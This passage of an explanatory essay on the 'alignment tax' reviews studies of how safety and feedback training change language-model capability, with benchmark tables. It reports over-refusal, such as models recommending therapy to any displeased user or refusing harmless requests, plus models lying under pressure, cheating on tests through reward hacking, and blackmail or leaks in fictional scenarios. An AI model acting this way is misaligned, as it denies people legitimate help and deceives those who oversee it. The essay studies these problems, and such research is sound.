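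This training lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests. Ouyang and colleagues called the loss an alignment tax and tried to reduce it by mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the last stage, so that the model would stay good at predicting that text while it learned to earn higher scores from the reward model. The table shows results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt contained a few worked examples. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

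| Test | GPT-3 | After human feedback | With pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading and calculating (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation, French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Most of the loss was therefore avoidable. But mixing in pretraining text helped less when the prompt contained no worked examples. On DROP, the score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and the mixing raised it only to 15.2. A model trained on demonstrations alone scored 15.8, so much of that loss may come from the demonstrations rather than the rewards.

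Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. Raising it to 100 times its default on their smallest model reduced the reward without restoring the scores, so staying close to the starting model is evidently not enough to protect particular skills.

Mixing pretraining text into the last stage of training reduced the loss in performance but took more computing power, because it doubled the length of that stage. Even so, the last stage of training the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

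### A small model that people preferred

Contractors preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions.

The small model still scored well below the large GPT-3 on the HellaSwag test, at 55.9 against 79.1. The contractors, however, were judging answers to requests like those OpenAI's customers sent. More than half of these asked for writing or ideas, and only about 18% resembled the question-answering and classification tasks common in public tests. The contractors could easily prefer a model that attempted the task to one that knew more but went off topic. Whether InstructGPT lost or gained capability therefore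 depends on whether capability means test scores or usefulness to customers.

### Does the tax disappear in large models?

A month later, Anthropic published a more optimistic result. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of the same seven sizes as Askell and colleagues and averaged their accuracy over seven public tests. When the prompt contained no worked examples, training lowered the average for small models but raised it for those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. These large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. When the prompt contained worked examples, the large models' average stayed about the same. Bai and colleagues' answer to whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models was "an almost-categorical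 no."

The gain probably came from understanding the task better rather than from new knowledge, since it disappeared once examples made the task clear. The programming experiment supports this explanation. Models that already had extra training on Python code received feedback training on ordinary conversation, with hardly any code in it. The large models became slightly better at programming, but a prompt with a couple of code examples, without any feedback training, improved the largest model slightly more. Because the code training always came before the feedback training, the experiment doesn't test the sequence claim.

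InstructGPT does not fit the idea that the tax shrinks with size. Before Ouyang and colleagues mixed in pretraining text, their largest model lost the most on all four tests in the table. On SQuADv2, it lost 17.8 points, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model lost 10.8 and the 6-billion-parameter model lost 10.0. The pattern is the same when losses are measured as a share of the original score.

The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. Most of InstructGPT's largest losses were in reading comprehension and translation, which were not among Anthropic's seven tests. But both companies used HellaSwag, where Anthropic's large models improved and OpenAI's got worse, so the training itself must also have mattered. Bai and colleagues note that size may have made such a difference in their own results partly because they collected feedback mainly on answers from models with 52 billion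 parameters, so the data suited large models better than small ones. Size alone therefore does not reliably predict the tax.

### Averaging the old and new weights

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured the tax throughout training instead of only at the end. In each round, their 3-billion-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 requests, and they fine-tuned it on the highest-reward answer to each request. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined, so whether that test showed a bonus or a tax depended on when training stopped.

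They then compared ways to limit the damage, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and adjusting only a small number of new weights. All of these reduced the tax, but they also reduced the reward. The best compromise in nearly every comparison came from a very simple method, which averages the model's weights from before and after feedback training:

averaged weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after

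If a weight was 0.40 before training and 0.60 after it, an α of 0.5 gives 0.50. Developers can try different values of α without training the model again. OpenAI's remedy of mixing in pretraining text did better on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. Lin and colleagues suggest that they mixed in too little text to protect every skill, about 0.03% of the pretraining data. Many developers also do not publish their pretraining data, so outsiders who fine-tune their models cannot use that remedy.

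Averaging may work because the two versions rely on partly different features of a text, so the combined model can use other features when one is misleading. This should help most in layers where the old and new tasks need similar features. Lin and colleagues expected these to be the layers closest to the input, which handle basic properties such as the meanings of words. When they averaged only those layers, both the reward and the test scores rose, so the fully trained model must have had room to improve on both.

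A refined version, with a different α for each group of layers, also improved two public models with about 7 billion parameters. For one of them, reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9, and the share of its answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4's rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. The second gain is small enough to be due to chance. These gains are measured against the models after alignment training, so they do not show how much of the original loss remained. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not eliminate the tax.

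### A more useful model is not always a safer one

These studies measure the combined effects of training, much of which was not about preventing harm. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors put helpfulness first when judging answers for training, even if a request was potentially harmful. InstructGPT therefore follows most harmful instructions. When asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but the advantage disappeared without that request. When asked for biased text, the largest InstructGPT model was more toxic than GPT-3, with an average toxicity score of 0.40 against 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1.

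InstructGPT's lower test scores are mostly a side effect of training it to follow instructions, and its popularity comes mostly from following them. We can't learn much from either about how much capability a model loses when it is trained to refuse dangerous requests. Truthfulness is a partial exception, because a model that makes things up less often is both safer and more useful. On tasks where the answer should use only the information in the request, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

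Comparing a model trained only to be helpful with one trained to be both helpful and harmless would isolate the effect of harmlessness training. Anthropic trained both kinds, and *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper from the company, describes the helpful and harmless model as significantly more harmless. But the large models' gains on public tests were measured by comparing the helpful and harmless model with one that had no feedback training, so they could all be due to the helpfulness training.

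The one direct comparison of usefulness comes from Bai and colleagues, who hired professional writers to compose ideal answers and asked crowdworkers to compare them with the models' answers. The crowdworkers preferred the helpful and harmless model's answers to the writers' 56% of the time, and the purely helpful model's answers 51% of the time. This suggests that harmlessness training did not make the model less useful for ordinary requests. The evidence is weak, though, because the requests were easy and the results did not agree well with the researchers' other rankings.

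### Helpfulness against harmlessness

The conflict was much clearer in the reward models. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reward model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. This happened because the more helpful answer can also be the more harmful one, as when someone asks how to rob a bank and gets a detailed plan.

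Larger reward models handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness better. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest. A larger model may be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which would let it apply a different standard to each.

At an earlier stage of the project, the language models had learned a crude way to be harmless. They overreacted in the same way to anything remotely sensitive, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. This over-refusal made the models much less useful.

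Bai and colleagues blame the way they collected their data. To find as many failures as possible, they had asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and then pick the more harmful of two answers. From this data the model could learn what to avoid, but not what a good response to a harmful request looks like. "I can't answer that" was enough for a high score, and learning when to say it is easier than learning to be helpful. Training on a larger share of helpfulness requests partly solved the problem. They also planned to collect the best possible answers to harmful requests, including ones that explain why a request is harmful.

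Over-refusal of this kind is avoidable, because a model that distinguishes an unhappy user from a dangerous one can be more helpful without being more harmful. But better data cannot let a model satisfy the bank robber and remain harmless, so the model must lose some helpfulness if every user's wishes count equally. A developer can treat this as a loss caused by safety or decide that helping with a robbery is not a capability worth having.

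### Why the old comparison no longer works

Comparing a model before and after post-training is no longer a good way to measure the alignment tax. Post-training in 2022 mostly taught models to follow instructions and avoid harm, but developers now also use it to teach mathematics, programming and long reasoning. The finished model can easily beat its pretrained version on those tasks even if safety training lowered its scores by several points. To measure the tax, a developer would have to publish results for two models with the same capability training, only one of which also had safety training.

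Researchers can make that comparison on models that anyone can download. The losses can be far larger than those of 2022. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model only on safety data. Its average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%, depending on the dataset.

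## Comparing safety scores across many models

Researchers need a model's weights and a lot of computing power to train it both with and without safety data. Testing finished models takes less computing power, so researchers can score dozens of them and see whether the safer ones are also more capable. Like the factory surveys, these comparisons cannot show what caused the differences.

Ren, Basart and colleagues made the first large comparison of this kind in *Safetywashing* (2024). They suspected that many safety benchmarks (standard tests of safety) mostly measure capability. If so, a developer could train a larger model, see its safety scores rise and present ordinary progress as safety work, which they call "safetywashing".

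### One capability score from twelve tests

Ren and colleagues gave 26 openly available chat models 12 capability tests, including mathematics problems, medical exam questions and common-sense puzzles. They repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which have had only pretraining.

They first rescaled each test so that the models' average was 0 and the standard deviation was 1. Then they combined the rescaled results into one number for each model:

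capability score = w₁ × (result on test 1) + … + w₁₂ × (result on test 12)

A method called principal component analysis sets the weights to spread the models' scores as far apart as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. A test gets a larger weight if its results agree with those of the other tests. If all 12 weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score about 3.5. The actual scores ran from −7.6 for the smallest model to 4.9 for the best. The score accounted for 71% of the variation in the chat models' results, because a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

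Next, Ren and colleagues scored the models on each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They compared the safety and capability rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is +1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so a safety test that correlates about as strongly with capability is hardly distinct from a capability test. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

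### Which safety scores rose and which fell

| Safety benchmark | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI (QuALITY) | +0.89 | +0.91 |
| Recognising right and wrong (ETHICS) | +0.82 | +0.70 |
| Language puzzles chosen to fool older models (ANLI) | +0.82 | – |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +0.81 | +0.70 |
| Quality of conversation (MT-Bench) | +0.79 | +0.64 |
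| Hard science questions, also used in research on supervision (GPQA) | +0.78 | +0.80 |
| People's preferences between answers (Chatbot Arena) | +0.62 | – |
| Equal treatment of groups in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | +0.33 | +0.14 |
| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | +0.29 | −0.32 |
| Resisting computer-generated strings that break refusals (GCG) | −0.28 | – |
| Resisting human-written tricks (jailbreaks) | −0.31 | – |
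| Avoiding biased guesses (BBQ, ambiguous questions) | −0.37 | +0.31 |
| Resisting tricks written by another model (TAP) | −0.43 | – |
| Avoiding harm in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 | −0.48 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user (sycophancy) | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for chemical weapons (WMDP) | −0.81 | – |
| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.86 | – |
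| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 | – |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks examined rose strongly with capability. The correlations in the middle of the table are imprecise. With 26 models, a correlation of +0.33 is compatible with anything from about −0.1 to +0.6, and even that range is too narrow because eight of the models belong to a single family, Qwen1.5.

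### Two readings of a high correlation

A safety benchmark may rise with capability because it measures capability under another name. Ren and colleagues demonstrate this for calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. That score is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + average of p × (1 − p)

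Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.05 and 0.24 (lower is better), so the more accurate model looks about five times better. Across the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of +0.96 with accuracy, while calibration error measured separately had a correlation of only +0.20.

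The large negative figures for weapons knowledge have a similar explanation. WMDP is a knowledge test scored in reverse, so a model that knows more science almost inevitably looks less safe. That knowledge does add danger if someone gets past the model's refusals, but the score doesn't show that capable models are more willing to help.

Greater capability can also make models safer in some ways. For example, models with more medical knowledge will do better on a test of whether they warn people about dangerous combinations of medicines, and their users will come to less harm. Scores on this test would correlate with capability as strongly as scores on a capability test mislabelled as a safety test, so the correlation alone cannot show whether a test measures safety.

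### The recommendation and its critics

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability. They want designers to look for safety properties that do not improve with capability, and developers to claim safety progress only when it exceeds what greater capability would bring anyway. The Center for AI Safety, where many of the team worked, now ranks models for risk on a leaderboard separate from its text and vision rankings, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* (2025).

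This advice could steer researchers away from useful properties that depend on capability, such as the warnings about medicines. In a companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team answers that these properties will improve as models do, so safety researchers should focus their limited resources on other properties. That makes sense if the properties improve before their absence causes harm, and if they stay correlated with capability. The team notes that TruthfulQA scores were less closely correlated with capability in weaker models, and predicts a similar change for sycophancy.

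The post also describes the ideal safety technique as one that makes as many safety properties as possible improve with capability. Such a technique would raise the relevant benchmarks' correlations with capability, so a high correlation can be a sign of success even though it makes a benchmark look more prone to safetywashing.

A commenter on the post argued that more capable models tend to be newer, and that their developers may have applied more safety research to them. The commenter added that someone could lower a correlation by choosing which models to include. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on the sample, and thought the method worked best within one family or class of models.

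### How a correlation can hide a loss

An invented example shows how serious the commenter's problem could be. Three developers give their models safety training, and the richer ones also build more capable models. Each £1 million spent on safety training raises the share of harmful requests a model refuses by ten percentage points and lowers its capability score by one point.

| Developer | Safety training | Capability, before and after | Harmful requests refused, before and after |
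|---|---|---|---|
| Small | £1 million | 50 → 49 | 40% → 50% |
| Medium | £3 million | 65 → 62 | 40% → 70% |
| Large | £5 million | 80 → 75 | 40% → 90% |

Safety training made every model less capable, and the safest model lost the most capability. But a researcher who tests only the released models finds a correlation of +1 between safety and capability.

Safety training after pretraining can't explain everything in the 2024 results, because base models have had none and their scores on ETHICS, TruthfulQA and QuALITY also rose with capability. General ability is the more likely explanation for those tests. On two of the bias tests, the correlation with capability changed sign between base and chat models, so post-training may have affected the scores, although correlations that weak could also differ by chance.

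Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences in funding. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this for six developers with at least four models each. The average correlation with capability was −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks, but the signs differed between developers. These figures still don't isolate the effect of safety training, since a developer may give its newer models more safety training and more capability training.

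### Do newer models show the same pattern?

The closest repeat of the 2024 study largely supports its findings. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 48 benchmarks and found similar results for models released before and after October 2024. Scores on ethics tests again rose with capability, while scores on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour fell sharply. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the unsafe-behaviour group includes WMDP and the sycophancy test used in the 2024 study.

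They also found that BBQ accuracy, often the only measure of bias in recent commercial releases, correlates more strongly with reasoning ability than with other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John out of prejudice or because it reasons badly, and the score does not distinguish between these causes.

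On refusal tests, by contrast, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. An ordinary capability test would miss this loss of usefulness because it contains few questions that a cautious model would decline.

Results for AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools, are less settled. In Wang and colleagues' main sample of about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, those with higher scores on two knowledge tests tended to complete more retail tasks (correlation +0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks (−0.44). Resistance to jailbreaks was almost unrelated to knowledge (+0.08). When they added about 20 more models, the correlation for avoiding blackmail and leaks moved to −0.16 and the one for jailbreak resistance to +0.34, though chance could explain either change. *PropensityBench* (2025) likewise found a correlation of only about +0.10 between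 general capability and safe behaviour by agents.

Wang and colleagues had earlier found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Scores can also depend on the scoring method. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) combined the questions from five benchmarks with each of their scoring methods and found that the scoring method affected the results more than the questions did. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores only because filters blocked the requests before they reached the models.

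### Deception

TruthfulQA rewards a model for knowing the truth, but a model can know the truth and still lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured accuracy and honesty separately. They asked a model neutral questions to establish what it believed, then pressured it to say something else, and counted a lie when it contradicted its own belief. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated at +0.87 with accurate beliefs but −0.60 with honesty.

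The negative figure may exaggerate the problem. A model could be counted as lying about a question only if it had a consistent belief about it, so weaker models may have looked honest partly because they knew less.

Nine more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT 5.6, show no single relationship between capability and deception. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave each model pairs of tasks that were identical except that one added a reason or opportunity to deceive. With that addition, more capable models generally deceived less in tasks that used tools, but slightly more in programming. In long tasks, many models deceived almost every time, so capability made little visible difference. Nine models are too few to establish any of these trends, but they show that similarly capable models can behave very differently. In programming tasks with the added reason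 or opportunity, Claude Opus 5 deceived in 64%, compared with 32% for GPT 5.6-Sol.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting the way a task is marked instead of doing the task. *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (2025) found no clear link between reward hacking and capability. OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat on a quiz four times, while its less capable o4-mini tried 23 times, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more often than the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

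*EvilGenie* (2025) found that Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less on programming problems as they became more capable, but it could not rule out that the cheating had merely moved to harder problems. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) makes this plausible, since it found that more models tended to attempt cheating on harder tasks. However, it also reports that recent Claude models no longer show the problem users had complained about.

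A weak model can also look honest because it never gets far enough to cheat. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 20.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, at 76.1%. But more than half of Kimi's runs produced no experiments, and its rate in the remaining runs was 46.8%. Similarly, AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and the small Llama 3.1 8B ranked first on it among 18 models.

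*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) avoids this by reporting how often models cheat in text-based games alongside how often they win without cheating. Only GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were on the frontier of these two measures, which suggests that the developers of the other models could still have improved one measure without worsening the other.

### Better scores and greater risk

A model can improve on every safety test and still become more dangerous. Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes the model as apparently the best-aligned the company had released, but also more capable of working around restrictions. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. Anthropic later rated the model's successor, Mythos 5, slightly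 below Mythos Preview on alignment.

Safety scores usually measure how often a model misbehaves, but risk also depends on how much harm each failure does. If a new model misbehaves half as often but each failure does three times as much harm, its score improves even though the expected harm rises by 50%.

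## Safety training after reasoning training

Testing a model after each stage of training shows the effect of safety training more clearly than comparing finished models. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Tax*, using a pipeline that teaches a model to reason and then to refuse harmful requests. They based the pipeline on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose developers followed its reasoning training with a stage meant to make it more helpful and less harmful.

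### What each stage gained and lost

Huang and colleagues started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that followed instructions and already refused most harmful requests. For the reasoning stage, they downloaded s1.1-32B, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on problems with long worked solutions. They then fine-tuned all of its weights in five passes through 1,000 safety examples.

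The study used two sets of examples for safety training. In DirectRefusal, which was created for the study, every harmful question comes with the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. In SafeChain, the refusal follows a long chain of reasoning about the request.

Reasoning accuracy is the share of correct answers, averaged over AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions to which the model gave a harmful answer, as judged by a separate moderation model.

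| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then reasoned refusals instead | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training more than tripled the share of harmful answers. Training the model on short refusals then almost eliminated them, but left it worse on all three tests than the original model, before reasoning training. Training it on reasoned refusals instead preserved about two thirds of the gain in accuracy, but it still gave nearly twice as many harmful answers as the original. Neither finished model beat the original on both accuracy and safety.

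The harmful score covers mild offences as well as serious ones. For example, the moderation model marked the correct Spanish equivalent of an English swear word as harmful. Huang and colleagues also did not test whether the models still answered harmless requests, so a low score could reflect either good judgment or a habit of refusing.

They repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, this time measuring accuracy only on GPQA. The original scored 40.4%.

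| Model | GPQA accuracy: reasoning training, then short refusals, or reasoned refusals | Harmful answers at the same points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6%, 40.4%, 54.5% | 50.7%, 6.3%, 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5%, 34.8%, 41.4% | 29.5%, 1.2%, 30.5% |

Training on short refusals again greatly improved safety but lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Training on reasoned refusals had less consistent results. It barely affected the DeepSeek model's accuracy, but the model still answered 42.1% of the questions harmfully. LIMO lost eight points of accuracy without becoming any safer.

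### How learning to reason weakens refusals

A model can become less safe after reasoning training even if the training data contains nothing harmful. One likely cause is forgetting, in which later training changes weights that an earlier ability depends on. If a model is trained on mathematics for thousands of steps with no refusals, nothing in that training preserves its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

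Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, examined this loss inside the model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. The share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

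The models could still recognise harmful requests. A simple classifier could use their internal activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy, both before and after reasoning training. A second classifier, built to predict whether the model would refuse, did no better after the training than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning training had weakened the link between recognising harm and refusing.

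Zhu and colleagues looked for models that became less safe while keeping their reasoning ability, but they did not find this combination in every case. It was absent in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, in two models from other families, and in the 3-billion-parameter model after training on a different mathematics dataset. In several of these cases, reasoning also got worse, so they are not clear evidence that models stay safe.

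Thinking at length may also make a model less safe without any forgetting. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models that users can switch between answering directly and thinking first, with the same weights in both modes. Thinking raised the share of unsafe answers at all four model sizes. The share rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model but only from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model, where the difference could be due to chance. This effect is smaller than the rise from 16.7% to 60.4% in Huang and colleagues' main experiment, so forgetting may still account for most of that rise.

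Developers can try to prevent the loss during the reasoning stage instead of repairing it later. Zhu and colleagues located a direction in the model's internal activity that separates refusing from complying, and penalised movement along it:

training loss = error in predicting the reasoning data + 0.5 × average squared movement along the safety direction

With the penalty, the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled returned to 10.0% and 11.3%. GPQA accuracy was 2.7 and 4.4 points lower than after reasoning training without the penalty, but differences this small could be due to chance. The method has not had a hard test, because the reasoning training had hardly improved these models' reasoning. To gain 23 points, as s1.1-32B did, a model may need larger internal changes that the penalty would obstruct.

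### Why learning to refuse weakens reasoning

Safety training also causes forgetting, since a model trained only on refusals gets no practice at mathematics. But this does not explain why 1,000 short examples do so much damage. Researchers have proposed three more specific causes.

Full fine-tuning may change the model in far more ways than refusing requires. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, measured how a 14-billion-parameter model's weights changed when they trained it to refuse. In most layers, the change was spread over the equivalent of 40 to 100 independent directions. Earlier research suggests that one or a few directions largely control refusal, so most of the change may have been unnecessary, and it could have disturbed weights the model needs for reasoning.

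Their mathematical model of forgetting uses two simple prediction tasks that rely on different features of the input. In the data for the new task, the features that matter for the old task contain only noise. Unrestricted training therefore drives the weights on those features to zero, and the model ends up no better at the old task than if it always answered zero. A restricted update does less damage:

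share of the old skill lost ≤ (directions in the update − directions the new task needs) ÷ directions the old skill is spread over

Suppose refusing needs one direction and the update allows five. The model loses at most about 4% of the old skill if that skill is spread evenly over 100 directions, but could lose half if it is spread over only eight. A language model is far more complicated than this, and nobody has measured how many directions reasoning uses.

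Another possible cause is that short refusals teach the model to stop thinking early. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing the reasoning from the refusal examples while keeping it in the harmless ones. An 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell from 67.6% to 64.1%, and the model became less safe. The smallest model tested lost two points of accuracy but became slightly safer. Lee and colleagues suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking may disrupt what the model has learned, but note that their experiment does not isolate this mechanism.

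Early stopping cannot be the whole explanation, because examples with long reasoning can also do damage. Xie and colleagues, who found losses of 17 to 39 points in a 7-billion-parameter model, attribute these losses to the unfamiliar style of the examples. Other models or people usually write safety data, so training on it pulls the model away from its own way of reasoning. Lee and colleagues found support for this when they had two models of similar size write safety examples for each other. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on the DeepSeek model's examples.

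Huang and colleagues did not run a comparison to separate these causes from the effect of the safety content. They could have trained another copy of s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short thoughts and answers. If that copy's reasoning had declined as much, the "safety tax" would be a result of careless fine-tuning rather than of the safety content.

### Testing the word "unavoidable"

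Huang and colleagues conclude that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety in this pipeline. They tested only two datasets and one way of training, so their results don't rule out a better method. They acknowledge that the findings may not apply to reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used for its safety stage.

Earlier evidence suggested that safety training does not have to weaken reasoning. Jiang and colleagues, who created SafeChain, had reported that training on it made models safer and improved their results on some reasoning tests. Huang and colleagues, however, found reasoning losses on all three of their tests. When Lee and colleagues later trained seven models on SafeChain, average reasoning accuracy fell in five and rose in two. In Qwen3-8B it rose from 76.1% to 78.7%, but the share of harmful answers on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests,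 also rose, from 35.1% to 41.2%. SafeChain can therefore help reasoning in some models, but it does not reliably make them safer.

#### Changing fewer weights

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a small correction. In its simplest form, called rank 1, the correction to a whole table of weights comes from two lists of numbers:

new weight in row i, column j = old weight + scale × bᵢ × aⱼ

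A table with 5,120 rows and 13,824 columns has about 71 million weights, but the two lists contain only 18,944 numbers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three reasoning models this way on DirectRefusal. The models became about as safe as with full fine-tuning, and their reasoning stayed close to its original level, with slight losses in some cases, such as the 14-billion-parameter model's programming, and small gains in others. Both methods used the same short refusals, so early stopping does not inevitably ruin a model's reasoning.

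The method did not work well on a 1.5-billion-parameter model without reasoning training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that following instructions is a simpler skill, spread over fewer directions. The result fits their theory, but the model was also much smaller than the others.

They did not check for over-refusal, which Lee and colleagues' results suggest is a serious problem. Lee and colleagues also trained on DirectRefusal with LoRA, but in a different configuration. Their seven models lost at most 4.7 points of average reasoning accuracy but refused between 8% and 84% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which only sound dangerous. A low-rank update can preserve mathematical ability while the model becomes much less useful in other ways.

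Latif and colleagues limited the changes differently. They repeatedly tried 30 random variations of a small reasoning model's weights, moved the weights towards the variations that scored best, and kept pulling them back towards their original values. Unsafe responses fell by only about a third, from 15.4% to 9.9%, while accuracy on 200 mathematics problems barely changed, from 93.0% to 92.5%. Without pulling the weights back, unsafe responses fell only to 13.8%. The same AI judge scored responses in both training and testing.

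#### Safety data in the model's own style

Xie and colleagues asked the model to put each safety example into its own words before training on it. They kept the original wording when a rewrite ran too long or commented on the task. Using the rewritten examples raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after DirectRefusal training from 18.5% to 48.7%, compared with 57.8% before any safety training. For s1.1-32B, it raised accuracy from 47.0% to 60.1%, compared with 68.4% before safety training.

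Rewriting therefore recovered most of the loss, but made the models slightly less safe. The 32-billion-parameter model failed on 18% of a set of jailbreaks, compared with 8% under the original wording. Rewriting another dataset helped much less, raising accuracy from 40.7% to 44.1%.

Combining the rewritten data with low-rank updates worked best. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose slightly, to 59.2%, while harmful answers fell from 55.1% to 4.7%. With the original wording, low-rank training left reasoning intact but had no effect on safety. Scores on three safety tests were identical to those of the model before safety training, so the training may have been too weak to have any effect.

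Xie and colleagues also found that training on just ten short refusals raised the model's average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, so much of the damage from 1,000 examples may have been unnecessary. But the ten examples also made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests in XSTest, all of which it had previously answered.

Lee and colleagues had the model write its own safety data. They told it that a request was harmful and instructed it to refuse, recorded its reasoning and answer, and discarded any response that a safety filter rejected. They then trained the model on the remaining responses without the instruction, along with its own answers to harmless requests.

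After safety training, Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, while its average reasoning accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. Its refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, from 0.8% to 2.8%. This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that safety training always reduces capability, although the filter that selected the training data also judged which answers were harmful. The method worked less well on DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model, which kept its reasoning ability but still answered 27.1% of the HarmBench requests harmfully. Training on a rival dataset reduced that to 21.3% but lowered reasoning accuracy by about three points, so the developer of that model still had to choose between safer answers and better reasoning.

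#### Verifiable rewards

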